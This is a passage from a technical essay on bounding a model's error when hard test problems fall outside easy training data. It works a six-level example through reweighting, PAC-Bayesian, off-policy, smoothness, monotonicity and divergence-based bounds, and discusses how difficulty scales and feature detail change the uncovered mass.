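At *B* = 1 the charge equals the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of problems. In the example, the gap is largest for levels 4 to 6, which make up 70 percent of the target and 10 percent of the source. The charge falls as *B* rises, and once *B* reaches 30, the largest ratio in the example, it is at its minimum, the uncovered mass *u*.

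Lowering the cap always loosens the exact bound, by the excess multiplied by the difference between *M* and the model's actual loss there. In the example, a cap isn't worth using even with only 1,000 labels, because going from no cap to *B* = 5 cuts the usual 95 percent margin for the first term by about 6 points but raises the bound by 20 points.

A cap does help with kinds of problem so rare that the sample will probably miss them. Suppose one kind makes up one source problem in 10,000 and 3 percent of the target, a ratio of 300. About 90 percent of samples of 1,000 contain no problem of this kind, so the uncapped estimate counts no errors on it. In the other samples, a single mistake adds 30 percentage points. A cap of 10 avoids both outcomes by counting 2.9 points of target mass as errors. The developer loses little, because one or two labels give almost no information about the error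 rate on that kind.

Changing units or splitting a kind evenly doesn't change the capped bound, but an uneven split can raise it. If the target favours some level 4 topics much more than the source does, a finer list shows the high ratios for those topics, which the coarser list averaged with lower ones.

### Summaries that remove the gap

The larger loophole is to describe problems so coarsely that nothing is uncovered. Neural networks do something like this, because they turn each input into an internal summary, or *representation*, and answer from that. Johansson and colleagues allow for this in their Theorem 2, which applies the threshold bound to summaries instead of full problems and adds a third term, *η*:

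target risk ≤ reweighted source error + *M* × (excess mass of summaries) + *η*

On the target summaries, the term *η* is the difference between the risk computed with the target's real answers and the risk computed with the answers that go with each summary in the source. Estimating it requires target labels, which the developer does not have.

In the apple problems, if the summaries keep only the two numbers and the word "more", their mix can be exactly the same on the worksheets and the exam. The first two terms are then zero for the pupil who always adds, but *η* is 0.5 if half the exam problems call for subtraction.

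In their square example the full points do not overlap, so *u* is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Either coordinate on its own has the same distribution in source and target, so the visible terms of the bound fall to zero. All of the difference between the rule that is always right on the target and the one that is always wrong is in *η*. (The printed example gives both results to the same coordinate, which looks like a misprint.)

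A developer can shrink the visible term for uncovered mass only by discarding information, and then has to argue that the discarded information does not affect the answer.

The worst-case bound can be much higher than the actual error. A standard test of domain adaptation goes from MNIST, which has handwritten digits in black and white, to MNIST-M, which has digits laid over random colour photographs. MNIST contains no colour images, so the uncovered mass *u* is 1 and the worst-case bound on error is 100 percent. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier papers that report accuracy on MNIST-M of over 55 percent after training on MNIST alone, over 80 percent when training also uses unlabelled target images, and over 95 percent with labelled ones. Random guessing among ten digits would get 10 percent.

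The true error without adaptation was thus below 45 percent, less than half of what the bound allows. Johansson and colleagues think the results support the idea that some summary makes the two sets alike and still determines the digit. The shape of the strokes is the obvious candidate. The bound is still correct, because no one could have derived those accuracies from the MNIST labels alone. But it is useless for comparing methods here, since it allows 100 percent error for both the network with 55 percent accuracy and the one with 80 percent.

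### A committee of voters

*A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2016) bounds the error of a committee of classifiers, or *voters*, on yes-or-no problems. Each voter has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers in PAC-Bayesian theory, a branch of learning theory, usually study the *Gibbs risk*, the chance that a voter drawn with probability equal to its weight gets a random problem wrong.

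Their bound starts from an identity. Draw two voters independently. If they disagree on a yes-or-no problem, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree, both are right or both are wrong. So the Gibbs risk is half the chance that they disagree plus the chance that both are wrong. Measuring disagreement takes no labels, so a developer can measure it on the target directly. Only the chance that both are wrong, the *joint error*, has to come from the source. This gives

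target Gibbs risk ≤ ½ × target disagreement + *β* × source joint error + *η*′

The paper's algorithm uses the version in which *β* is the largest density ratio on the source support. The paper also gives a family of versions that use averaged ratios and raise the joint error to a power below 1. The last term, written *η*′ here to distinguish it from Johansson's *η*, is the uncovered mass multiplied by the worst voter's error on uncovered problems. Measuring that error requires labels, but the error is at most 1, so *η*′ never exceeds the uncovered mass.

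As a numerical example of the bound, suppose the six levels consist of yes-or-no problems, such as whether a given solution is correct. On each problem in levels 1 to 5, the share of voters who are wrong equals that level's error rate. On level 6, the committee always splits 70 to 30.

- Half the target disagreement is 0.121, of which level 6 contributes 0.042.
- The source joint error is 0.00266, and multiplying it by the largest ratio, 30, gives 0.080.
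- The uncovered term is at most 0.20.

The total is 0.401, compared with 0.294 from the simple bound in the previous section for the same committee. Most of the difference comes from multiplying the joint error at every level by 30, a ratio that holds only at level 5. The rest comes from counting level 6 twice, once in the disagreement and again at full loss. In the proof, Germain and colleagues subtract half the disagreement on the uncovered part, then drop the subtraction to simplify the formula.

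The committee's disagreement could tighten the bound further. If the committee splits 70 to 30 on a problem, a randomly drawn voter has at most a 70 percent chance of being wrong, whichever answer is correct. Level 6 can therefore add at most 0.14 to the Gibbs risk, and the bound falls to 0.234. This is the same advantage that random guessing gives, and the developer can measure it without labels.

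It disappears when the committee has to give one answer by majority vote, because that answer can be wrong every time. By a standard result, the majority's error is at most twice the Gibbs risk. Germain and colleagues use this to get a bound for linear classifiers, but the uncovered term also doubles, so the bound is vacuous when more than half the target's mass is uncovered. In the example, doubling 0.401 gives about 0.80. But at most 20 percent of voters are ever wrong at levels 1 to 5, so the majority is always right there, and counting level 6 once at full loss gives 0.20, which shows that the doubling comes from the method of proof.

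Germain and colleagues assume that the uncovered region is small. Since *η*′ does not depend on the weights of the voters, they can leave it out when they search for the best weights. This is reasonable for training a classifier, but a guarantee must include *η*′. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same result, repeats the condition that the "volume" of the target lying apart from the source has to be small for adaptation to succeed.

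Their term also covers slightly more than *u*, because they define the support over pairs of a problem and its answer. A familiar problem with a new answer therefore counts as uncovered. For example, the equation x² + 1 = 0 is in both the early and the later algebra course, but only the later course pairs it with the answer ±i. If covariate shift holds exactly, the two ways of counting give the same result.

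### Logged decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses the logs of an old decision rule to judge a new one, usually by reweighting the logged rewards in the same way. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) examines what happens when the old rule never made some choices, such as showing a certain product to a certain customer.

Sachdeva and colleagues prove that when some choices are missing from the data, the reweighted estimate is too low, on average, by exactly the reward the new policy would earn on those choices. Reweighting in effect gives every missing choice a reward of zero. This is cautious if rewards run from 0 to 1, because zero is then the worst outcome and the estimate is the low end of the possible values. If rewards run from −1 to 0, zero is the best outcome, so the estimate is no longer cautious. When Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards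 in an experiment from the first scale to the second, the policies learned by plain reweighting became much worse.

The lowest possible loss is zero, so reweighting without a term for uncovered mass gives the lower end of the interval, which is 0.094 in the six-level example.

The *support divergence* is the probability that the new rule makes a choice the old rule never could, which is *u* for pairs of customer and product. Sachdeva and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting loss that holds however much data there is. For some possible rewards, the rule with the highest estimated reward earns less than the best rule by at least the range of rewards multiplied by the largest support divergence among the candidates. In their illustration, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good rule earns −0.1 and a bad one earns −0.7. If 60 percent of the bad rule's choices are missing from the logs and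 each would earn −1, its estimated reward is also −0.1.

One badly covered candidate is enough to cause this. An exam, however, fixes the mix of problems, so every model has the same *u* unless it may decline questions. Choosing by reweighted error can still pick the wrong model, because the model with lower error on the covered problems may do worse on level 6.

Sachdeva and colleagues also show how to measure the support divergence without listing the missing choices. The average weight in the logs is, in expectation, 1 minus the support divergence. In the six-level example the average weight is 0.80, so *u* is 0.20. The method requires exact weights. Logs often record the probability of each choice, but nobody records the probability that a worksheet author would write a given problem.

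The method is also imprecise when some weights are large. With 1,000 worksheet problems, the standard error of the average weight is 9.5 points, compared with 1.3 points for sorting 1,000 target problems into levels and counting them. The published guarantee is weaker still, and requires about 7.4 million records to estimate the support divergence to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence when the old rule's rarest choices have a probability of 1 percent.

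A common way to stabilize the estimate is to divide it by the average weight. In the example, this raises 0.094 to 0.1175, the missing-at-random figure. The division assumes that uncovered problems are missing at random instead of counting them all as errors, though it looks like a technical correction.

Another common practice is to clip large weights. This reduces the variation between samples, but Sachdeva and colleagues stress that it cannot fix the bias they describe. The capped bound is valid because it adds the clipped mass back at full loss.

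They also tried counting missing choices as full losses during training, by giving each one the lowest possible reward. On image classification and credit-card data, this generally produced worse policies than their preferred method, which limits how often a new rule may make missing choices. Filling in the rewards with a regression model also did well, but its performance fell substantially when they hid input features from the model. Counting missing choices as full losses limits what could go wrong, but training this way steers the policy away from choices that may be good.

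Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, conclude that logged data alone generally cannot remove the bias when many actions are missing from the logs. Their method learns from the logs where it can and explores only the poorly covered actions, on new users. This is the same remedy as asking experts to label some of level 6. They allow one exception, when a reward model is learned well for every action, which requires some data on each action or an assumption that links them.

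### Whether the source has a rule for problems it never produces

All of these bounds need to compare answers in the source with answers in the target. The usual comparison is *concept shift*, the average difference between the source's labelling rule and the target's. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, argue that it has no definite value when the source misses part of the target. A 2019 bound by Zhao and colleagues computes this average twice, once over source problems and once over target problems, and uses the smaller result.

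A labelling rule gives the chance of each answer given a problem, which is the probability of the two occurring together divided by the probability of the problem. If a problem has probability zero, this ratio is undefined, and any value is consistent with the distribution. In the six-level example, we could define the source rule to give the correct answer on every level 6 problem or the wrong answer on every one, and both definitions would fit the worksheets. If the source and target rules agree on levels 1 to 5, the concept shift averaged over the target is 0 under the first definition and 0.20 under the second. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, state this result as a lemma and conclude that existing bounds of this kind are loose and impossible to estimate.

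A level 6 problem has a right answer whether or not any worksheet contains it, so covariate shift has a meaning outside the source support. That meaning comes from mathematics, and no number of worksheets can test it.

The argument does not affect the full-loss charge, which depends on how much of the target is uncovered and on the largest possible loss. Neither involves a source rule for level 6. The model's actual loss there depends on the target's answers, which exist even if nobody has written them down. The derivation of 0.294 used covariate shift only on levels 1 to 5, where the source rule has a definite value. The uncovered term of Germain and colleagues is unaffected for the same reason.

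The argument does affect *η* in Johansson's Theorem 2, because *η* compares source and target answers for every target summary, including those that never occur in the source. The bound still holds if *η* is restricted to summaries that can occur in the source, because the term for uncovered mass already allows for the largest loss on the others.

Chen and Xia instead match each target problem with nearby source problems and compare the answers within each match. They use optimal transport, which keeps the total distance between matched problems small. The matches always exist, so the measure has a definite value even when the source and target problems don't overlap. Their bound doesn't count uncovered problems as full loss, but it requires a model whose output changes only gradually as the problem changes.

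They tested the bound on a contest to predict how stable enzymes are, with 60 families of enzymes as the source and 120 others as targets. The estimated bounds were mostly a little above the measured errors. For easy-to-hard generalisation, a bound this close would be much better than an interval 20 points wide, but estimating concept shift uses labelled examples from the target. A school that had marked a random sample of exam answers could estimate the model's exam error directly from those marks.

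## Assumptions that reduce the charge below full loss

Labels on easy problems cannot rule out a model that gets every uncovered problem wrong, so reducing the charge requires an assumption. With zero-one loss, assuming that the error rate on uncovered problems is at most a ceiling *c* reduces the charge from *u* to *u* × *c*. In the six-level example, a ceiling of 0.30 at level 6 lowers the upper bound from 0.294 to 0.154. The ceiling is hard to justify without labels from level 6.

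### Smoothness

One justification is that the model's error rate changes gradually between similar problems. Formally, the assumption is that the error rates on any two problems differ by at most *L* times the distance between them, for a chosen number *L* and measure of distance. For example, if distance is the difference in level and *L* is 0.10, an error rate of 0.20 at level 5 implies a rate between 0.10 and 0.30 at level 6. The target error rate is then between 0.114 and 0.154, an interval 4 points wide instead of the 20 points without the assumption.

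Khan and colleagues solve the general problem for off-policy evaluation, where the unknowns are rewards instead of errors. They find the low end of the interval with a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints:

1. Give every case an unknown value, which stands for its expected outcome.
2. Fix the values of the covered cases at estimates from the records.
3. Require any two values to differ by at most *L* times the distance between the cases.
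4. Choose the remaining values to make the total over the uncovered cases as small as possible, weighting each by how likely the new rule is to make that choice.

A matching program maximizes the total to give the high end. Solving these programs directly is slow because, with n cases, the number of constraints grows as n² and the worst-case running time as n⁵.

Khan and colleagues prove that a simple formula gives the same answer. Each covered case sets a ceiling on each uncovered case, equal to the covered case's value plus *L* times the distance between them. The high end is the lowest of these ceilings, and the low end is the highest of the corresponding floors. If outcomes have a smallest and largest possible value, the formula cuts off the results there. Uncovered cases also constrain one another, but these constraints are redundant, because a path through another uncovered case is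 at least as long as the direct one and so gives a ceiling that is no lower. For level 6, level 5 gives a ceiling of 0.20 + 0.10, level 4 gives 0.10 + 0.20 and level 3 gives 0.06 + 0.30, so the high end is 0.30.

These limits converge slowly to the sharp bounds for the chosen *L* as the number of records grows. The mean squared error shrinks roughly as *n*^(−2/(*d* + 2)), where *n* is the number of records and *d* is the number of features. With five features, halving the typical error takes about 128 times as many records, compared with four times as many for the interval that assumes only a smallest and largest outcome.

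Khan and colleagues tested the method on one hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site was showing visitors articles at random. They discarded records to simulate a stricter rule, under which visitors who scored 0.5 or less on one feature saw only the more promising half of the articles. They then used the remaining 10,086 records to evaluate looser rules with a lower cut-off, and compared their intervals at *L* = 1 with the interval based only on the fact that a visitor either clicks or doesn't.

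| Cut-off in the new rule | Share of points uncovered | Reduction in interval width from smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |

The reduction is largest when the uncovered visitors are closest to the covered ones. Part of it probably comes from clicks being rare. The wider interval allows for every uncovered visitor clicking, which is implausible for a news page, and even a mild assumption rules it out. It is more plausible that a model gets every problem of a much harder kind wrong.

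The other experiment used 1,299 records from a yeast dataset, each in one of four classes. The old rule never chose a class that a fitted model gave a probability below 5 percent, and the reward was 1 for the correct class. With samples of 10,000 and *L* = 5, the interval contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 98.4 percent of trials, compared with 99.2 percent for the interval computed without the smoothness assumption. With *L* = 1, the program had no solution in any sample of that size, because the estimated outcomes on covered cases varied more steeply than that value of *L* allows.

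They did not report how much smoothness narrowed the yeast intervals relative to boundedness alone. They compared widths only with an earlier method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose intervals were roughly 40 to 50 percent wider. For this comparison they reduced each feature to 0 or 1 and set *L* to 1. Any two records with different features are then at least 1 apart, so smoothness does not limit how much their outcomes differ. The earlier method's intervals were wider because its confidence limits were wider.

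A developer can use the covered problems to find the minimum possible *L*, but not its true value. In the six-level example, the error rate rises by 0.10 between levels 4 and 5, so *L* must be at least 0.10. The upper bound of 0.154 uses this minimum, which is the most optimistic value that fits the labels. Khan and colleagues warn that outcomes may be much less smooth where there are no records, and that choosing among larger values of *L* takes judgement about the particular problem.

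They suggest working backwards from the decision. If the school will use the model only if its error rate is at most 20 percent, the level 6 error rate can be at most 53 percent, which holds if *L* is at most 0.33. The teachers then have to judge whether the error rate could jump by more than 33 points from one level to the next, which is a more concrete task than estimating *L* itself.

The result also depends on the chosen distance. A model that always gives the same answer to a given wording has an error rate of 0 or 1 on it, so its error rate can be smooth only over groups of problems. These groups must be broad enough to average over, which brings back the risk that a group mixes easy and hard problems. Khan and colleagues add that when there are many features, most cases are far apart and the bounds become loose.

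Smoothness also gives a weaker bound for problems further from the labelled ones. With *L* at 0.10, the ceiling is 0.70 five levels beyond level 5 and reaches 1 at eight levels beyond. *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer* (Viel, 2026) estimates averages by giving each unlabelled case the labels of its nearest labelled neighbours. The method sets the estimate to zero if the neighbours are too far away, because distant observations of a general smooth function give no relevant information. If the quantity is a model's loss, zero means a correct answer, so this rule cannot replace a charge. Viel's conditions also require the source to cover the target, which makes *u* zero.

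### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is the assumption that the error rate does not fall as difficulty rises. The level 6 error rate is then at least 0.20, the rate at level 5. This raises the lower end of the interval from 0.094 to 0.134, which excludes the missing-at-random figure of 0.1175. The upper end stays at 0.294 because monotonicity still allows an error rate of 100 percent at level 6.

Combining the two assumptions limits both ends.

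| Largest rise or fall per level (*L*) | Smoothness alone | Smoothness and monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.114 to 0.154 | 0.134 to 0.154 |
| 0.20 | 0.094 to 0.174 | 0.134 to 0.174 |
| 0.40 | 0.094 to 0.214 | 0.134 to 0.214 |
| 0.80 | 0.094 to 0.294 | 0.134 to 0.294 |

Khan and colleagues set up the same kind of linear program for monotonicity, with a medical risk score as their example. They also show that the simple formula can fail when monotonicity is combined with smoothness. Suppose an uncovered problem B is harder than a covered problem A in every respect, so its error rate is at least A's. Another uncovered problem, C, is close to B but neither harder nor easier than A in every respect. The best lower bound on C's error rate may then come from B instead of A. Because uncovered cases can constrain one another in this way, finding the bound requires solving the full program.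 This doesn't happen with a single scale and one uncovered level, as in the example.

Monotonicity can lower the upper bound if the uncovered problems are easier than some labelled ones. Suppose experts had labelled level 6 instead of level 5, and the model got 30 percent of it wrong. The error rate on level 5 would then be at most 30 percent, so level 5 would add at most 0.09 to the target error rate instead of 0.30. Under this assumption, a developer who can get only a few expert labels should use them on the hardest problems, because the error rate there limits the error rate on all easier problems.

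The five measured error rates rise with difficulty, which fits the assumption but doesn't establish it for level 6. The assumption's weak point is its reliance on difficulty ratings, which usually describe difficulty for people, not models. A level 6 problem that a teacher considers hard because it needs long but routine algebra might be easier for a model than a short level 4 puzzle.

### A restricted class of losses

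When source and target do not overlap, the worst-case bound is 100 percent, as with the black-and-white and coloured digits. Johansson and colleagues designed their Theorem 3 for this situation. It keeps the reweighted source error and the unobservable term *η* from Theorem 2, but replaces the charge of *M* times the excess mass. The developer names a class of loss functions and assumes that the model's expected loss, as a function of the problem's summary, belongs to it. The new charge is the largest gap that any function in the class could produce between its target total and its source total, counting only problems whose source density is below *ε*:

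charge = largest value, over the class, of |sum of (*q* − *p*) × loss where *p* < *ε*|

Suppose the class contains every loss between 0 and 1 that changes by at most 0.10 per level. If *ε* is 0.01, only level 6 counts as low density. A constant loss of 1 belongs to this class, so the charge is still 0.20 and the bound is still 0.294. The programs of Khan and colleagues would exclude this loss because it contradicts the measured error rates on levels 1 to 5, but Theorem 3 takes the largest gap over the whole class, including losses that don't fit the labels.

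A higher threshold gives a tighter bound. With *ε* above 0.40, every level counts towards the charge, and a constant loss produces no gap. The gap is largest when the loss rises by 0.10 at every level. Target problems are on average 2.19 levels harder than source problems, so the charge is 0.219. Adding the source error of 0.043 gives a bound of 0.262, compared with 0.643 from Theorem 2 at the same threshold. The 0.262 bound is still well above the 0.154 from smoothness with the measured rates, because it uses only the overall source error.

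Using less information helps when labels are scarce. With 1,000 easy labels, the standard error is about 0.6 points for the source error and 4.3 points for the reweighted error.

Johansson and colleagues say that Theorem 3 is tighter than Theorem 2 but needs stronger assumptions. They argue that a real loss is unlikely to be at its maximum wherever the target has more mass and zero wherever the source has more. For some classes of loss functions, they show how to estimate the charge from unlabelled samples. However, those samples cannot show that the model's loss belongs to the class, so the evidence for Theorem 3 is no better than the evidence for smoothness.

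### A restricted class of models

The best-known bound for domain adaptation needs no overlap and doesn't mention density ratios. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, developed it for a model chosen from a fixed class of yes-or-no classifiers:

target risk ≤ source risk + *d* + *λ*

The *divergence*, *d*, is the largest difference between source and target in how often two models from the class disagree. The *joint error*, *λ*, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any model in the class achieves. If some model does well on both distributions, and no two models disagree much more on the target than on the source, then any model that does well on the source also does well on the target.

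The two pupils with the apple problems illustrate the terms. To make the task yes-or-no, suppose each problem comes with a proposed answer, and each pupil says whether it is right. The proposed answer is the sum of the two numbers half of the time and the difference the other half. One pupil reads the problem, and the other always expects the sum. They agree on every worksheet problem and disagree on the half of the exam that calls for subtraction.

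- If the class contains both pupils, *d* is 0.5 and *λ* is 0, because the reader is always right. The bound is 0.5 for each of them, though the reader's true exam error is 0.
- If the class contains only the reader, *d* and *λ* are both 0, and so is the bound.
- If the class contains only the adder, *d* is 0 but *λ* is 0.5.

Marked worksheets and unmarked exam questions look the same for the two one-pupil classes, so nobody can tell which has the larger *λ*. Shrinking the class reduces *d*, which a developer can measure, but may raise *λ* and cannot lower it.

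If the class is unrestricted, *d* is the total variation distance, and *λ* is zero for problems with one right answer. The bound in the six-level example is then 0.043 + 0.60 = 0.643. If the class contains two models that agree on every covered problem and disagree on every uncovered one, *d* is at least *u*, so the bound can improve on the full-loss charge only if the class excludes such pairs. It is hard to argue that a class of large neural networks excludes them, because a large network could probably learn either pupil's method.

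Zhao and colleagues note in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) that a developer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled samples if the model class has limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels. They add that adaptation cannot be expected to succeed if the joint error *λ* is large, but estimating *λ* requires target labels. On the coloured digits, networks trained with target labels succeed, which shows that a good model for the target exists, but researchers know this only because they had the labels. Without those labels, a developer might measure *λ* in a subject where hard problems have known answers and assume that it carries over.

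Covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough for a developer to drop the assumption about *λ*. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied which assumptions suffice when a learner has labelled source data and unlabelled target data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports two of the negative results, that covariate shift is insufficient with either a small joint error or a small divergence alone. In both cases the learner can end up with an error above one half, with a probability above one half.

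The earlier examples show that neither a small joint error nor a small divergence is enough alone. The class with both pupils has zero joint error, but the worksheets alone give no reason to prefer the pupil who reads. In the square example, the class of rules based on the horizontal coordinate has zero divergence, yet the rule that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target point. If the divergence and the joint error are both small, the bound gives a guarantee, but only the divergence can be measured without target labels.

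*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that, even under very strong assumptions that make adaptation possible, the total sample needed can grow without limit as the number of possible problems grows. In some settings most of that sample can be unlabelled target problems, which would suit a developer who has many hard questions but few of the answers.

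### Are worst-case bounds too conservative?

Many applied researchers would rather accept an assumption than report a very wide interval. Kline and Santos (2013), in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions*, argue that worst-case bounds are "overly conservative" for most applied problems, because they allow for patterns of missing data that most researchers would consider implausible. They are equally critical of the missing-at-random assumption, which they say is popular more because it is convenient than because it is plausible.

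One proposal is a scale, *k*, that runs from 0, where the data are missing at random, to 1, which gives the worst-case bound. The value of *k* can be read as the share of the missing cases that may take the worst possible value, while the rest resemble the observed cases. In the six-level example, the upper bound is 0.1175 + 0.1765 × *k*, which runs from 0.1175 to 0.294.

Their main application is US wages. In the 1990 census, about 23 percent of the men in their sample had no usable weekly earnings figure. With worst-case bounds, the estimated increase in median earnings for each extra year of schooling could be anywhere from 1.5 to 16.3 percent. With *k* at 0.05, the range was 10.2 to 11.8 percent. Much of this narrowing came from a more precise way of calculating the confidence interval rather than from the assumption. The method behind the worst-case range gives 5.8 to 16.3 percent at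 the same *k*.

Kline and Santos also calculate how large *k* must be to overturn a conclusion, so that a reader can judge whether that much selection is likely. The finding that the return to schooling rose between 1980 and 1990 holds until *k* reaches about 0.175. The apparent change in its pattern between 1990 and 2000 no longer holds at a *k* of 0.05. The school can likewise calculate that an error limit of 20 percent holds until *k* reaches 0.47, which again means a level 6 error rate of 53 percent.

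Kline and Santos accept Horowitz and Manski's argument that worst-case bounds give common ground to researchers who disagree, but note that some will want stronger assumptions when the bounds are uninformative. Manski's point about credibility still applies, because a tighter interval is only as believable as the assumption that tightened it. According to *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022), most assumptions in domain adaptation are untestable in practice, and few papers test them even in controlled settings where it might be possible.

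Kline and Santos tested their assumption about missing earnings using tax records for a 1973 sample of workers, which included people who had not reported their earnings in the survey. People with very high or very low earnings were the most likely to be missing, so the data were not missing at random. The equivalent test for a mathematics model would be to have experts label a sample of level 6 problems.

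The complaint that worst-case bounds are too conservative is stronger for surveys than for hard problems. People who skip a question about earnings may earn much the same as those who answer, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that answers are missing at random and then allow a small departure. Level 6 problems, by contrast, lack labels because they are hard. In the example, a *k* of 0.05 gives an upper bound of 0.126, which is below the minimum of 0.134 implied by monotonicity. Starting the scale from the level 5 error rate would be more sensible, and would give an upper bound of 0.142 for the same *k*.

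### Errors that compound

The smoothness assumption produces the largest reductions in the example, so its plausibility matters most. One objection to it is that hard problems take many steps and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. Suppose the model gets each step right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others. It then solves an *s*-step problem with probability 0.98 to the power *s*. Problems with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 11 steps would have error rates of about 2, 4, 6, 10 and 20 percent, which match the measured rates for levels 1 to 5.

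If the error rate rises by at most 0.10 per level, level 6 problems can have at most 17 steps. If they had 25 steps, their error rate would be about 40 percent and the target error rate would be 0.173, above the supposed upper bound of 0.154. Data from the covered levels can't reveal that the assumption fails at level 6, because *L* = 0.10 fits those levels perfectly.

The bound becomes valid when distance is counted in steps instead of levels. Each extra step adds at most 2 percentage points to the error rate, and the increase shrinks as problems get longer because fewer solutions are still correct. With *L* at 0.02 per step, the maximum error rate for a 25-step problem is 0.20 + 14 × 0.02, or 0.48, and the resulting upper bound is 0.190. Compounding errors are therefore compatible with smoothness if distance is measured in steps and each step stays equally reliable.

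Both conditions are doubtful for hard mathematics. Counting a problem's steps usually requires solving it, which also gives the problem a label. The step count may also be a poor guide to difficulty for models, as it was on MATH. If reliability falls to 95 percent per step at level 6, the error rate on 25-step problems is 72 percent, far above the ceiling of 48 percent. A model that checks its work and corrects mistakes could have a lower error rate than this calculation gives.

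Smoothness is most plausible when harder problems are longer chains of the same steps, such as arithmetic with more digits or equations with more terms. Induction proofs, however, require a step that a model trained without them has not practised. If the model cannot do that step, it fails every induction proof, however short, and the full-loss charge is correct.

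## How much of a harder test set lies outside the easy training data

In the six-level example, the uncovered mass *u* was 0.20 because level 6 had a fifth of the target mass and none of the source mass in the table. Real problems don't come with such a table, so to calculate *u* a developer has to decide how to measure difficulty, how much detail to use when describing a problem, and which training data to count. Any of these decisions can change *u* a lot, even if the model and test set stay the same.

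### The difficulty scale

Many experiments define a hard problem as one that is longer than anything in the training data. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) is a typical case, with a model trained on three-step planning problems and tested on five-step ones. If the number of steps is part of the description, every test problem has zero probability under the source, so *u* is 1 and the worst-case bound on the error rate is 100 percent, even if the model solves every test problem. The experimenter fixes *u* by choosing the split, so it doesn't need to be measured.

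Other experiments use human judgements of difficulty, such as a question's school grade or an expert's rating. Two sets of questions can be completely separate on such a scale but overlap heavily on one based on which questions models get wrong.

Kordi and colleagues built a scale of the second kind. For each of six test sets, they collected published right-or-wrong results from 4,354 to 5,870 language models. They then fitted the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which jointly estimates an ability *θ* for each language model and a difficulty *β* for each question. The chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *β*))), so a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance, and one that is a unit more able has a 73 percent chance. The order of the questions by difficulty hardly changed when they refitted the scale with a random quarter of the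 models. Two newer models not used in the fit also did worse as the difficulty rose.

The human measures correlate only weakly with this scale. Most correlations were smaller than 0.3, and some were negative. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, questions with longer answers tended to be easier for models (correlation −0.28). Questions from any one school grade were spread roughly evenly over the scale. A third-grade science question about a force that pushes a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving was in the hardest tenth, while an eighth-grade question about dams was in the easiest tenth.

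The highest figure, 0.56 for answer length on MATH, conflicts with an appendix to the same paper, which lists only 0.49 and 0.42 as moderate correlations and describes the correlation with answer length as consistently negative. All the MATH questions were from level 5, so they could not be used to test MATH's own difficulty levels.

A rank correlation of 0.56 between human and model difficulty still leaves a lot of overlap. Suppose an experimenter trains on the easier half of a test set by the human measure and tests on the harder half, so *u* is 1 on the human scale. If the two scales follow a joint normal distribution with that rank correlation, the halves share 61 percent of their mass on the model scale. The 10 percent of questions that are hardest for models make up about 18 percent of the test half and 2 percent of the training half, a density ratio of about 8. With a correlation of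 0.3, the halves share 80 percent of their mass and that ratio is 2.5. In both cases *u* is zero on the model scale.

Kordi and colleagues cut each test set into ten groups by model difficulty, trained models on one group and found limited improvement on distant groups. The groups don't overlap in model difficulty, but questions of the same school grade appear in nearly all of them.

The model scale gives a smaller *u*, but placing a question on it requires answers from many models and an answer key to mark them. A developer who had keys for the hard problems could mark their own model's answers and would not need a bound. A problem can be placed on the human scale before anyone has solved it. The human scale also more closely matches which problems have labels, since people can label the problems they find easy. However, many of the problems that fall outside the training data on the human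 scale may be easy for the model, and the bound counts them all as errors.

### How much detail to keep

Earlier sections showed that *u* is close to 1 when problems are described by their exact wording and can be zero when they are described by subject alone. Between these extremes are descriptions with many features, such as length, vocabulary and the techniques a solution needs. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) explains why two groups described by many features rarely overlap well. Its groups are treated and untreated patients, but the same mathematics applies to target and source problems. A cap on the density ratio limits how far apart the two groups' averages can be, and the limit tightens as the number of features grows.

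Suppose no problem is more than 30 times as likely under the target as under the source, the largest ratio on the covered levels of the six-level example. With *p* independent features, each measured in units of its standard deviation, the average gap between the source and target means can be at most √29/√*p*. That is 0.54 standard deviations with 100 features and 0.054 with 10,000. Hard problems probably differ from easy ones by more than that on a typical feature, in which case the 30-fold cap fails. As D'Amour and colleagues point out, the limit need not shrink as features are added if a few underlying factors drive most of the variation.

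*u* can be zero even when the cap is not met. Suppose 10,000 independent features each have a normal distribution, with a mean 0.1 standard deviations higher in the target than in the source. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so *u* is zero. But a typical target problem is about 5 × 10²¹ times more likely under the target than under the source, and no source sample of realistic size would contain anything like it.

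The usual remedy is to compress the description into a summary. D'Amour and colleagues show that this is safe if the summary contains everything that distinguishes the two groups, because overlap in the summary then guarantees overlap in the full description. Difficulty level meets this condition if worksheet and exam writers choose problems in the same way within each level. If the level 4 problems are all algebra on the worksheets and all geometry on the exam, counting by level hides the gap.

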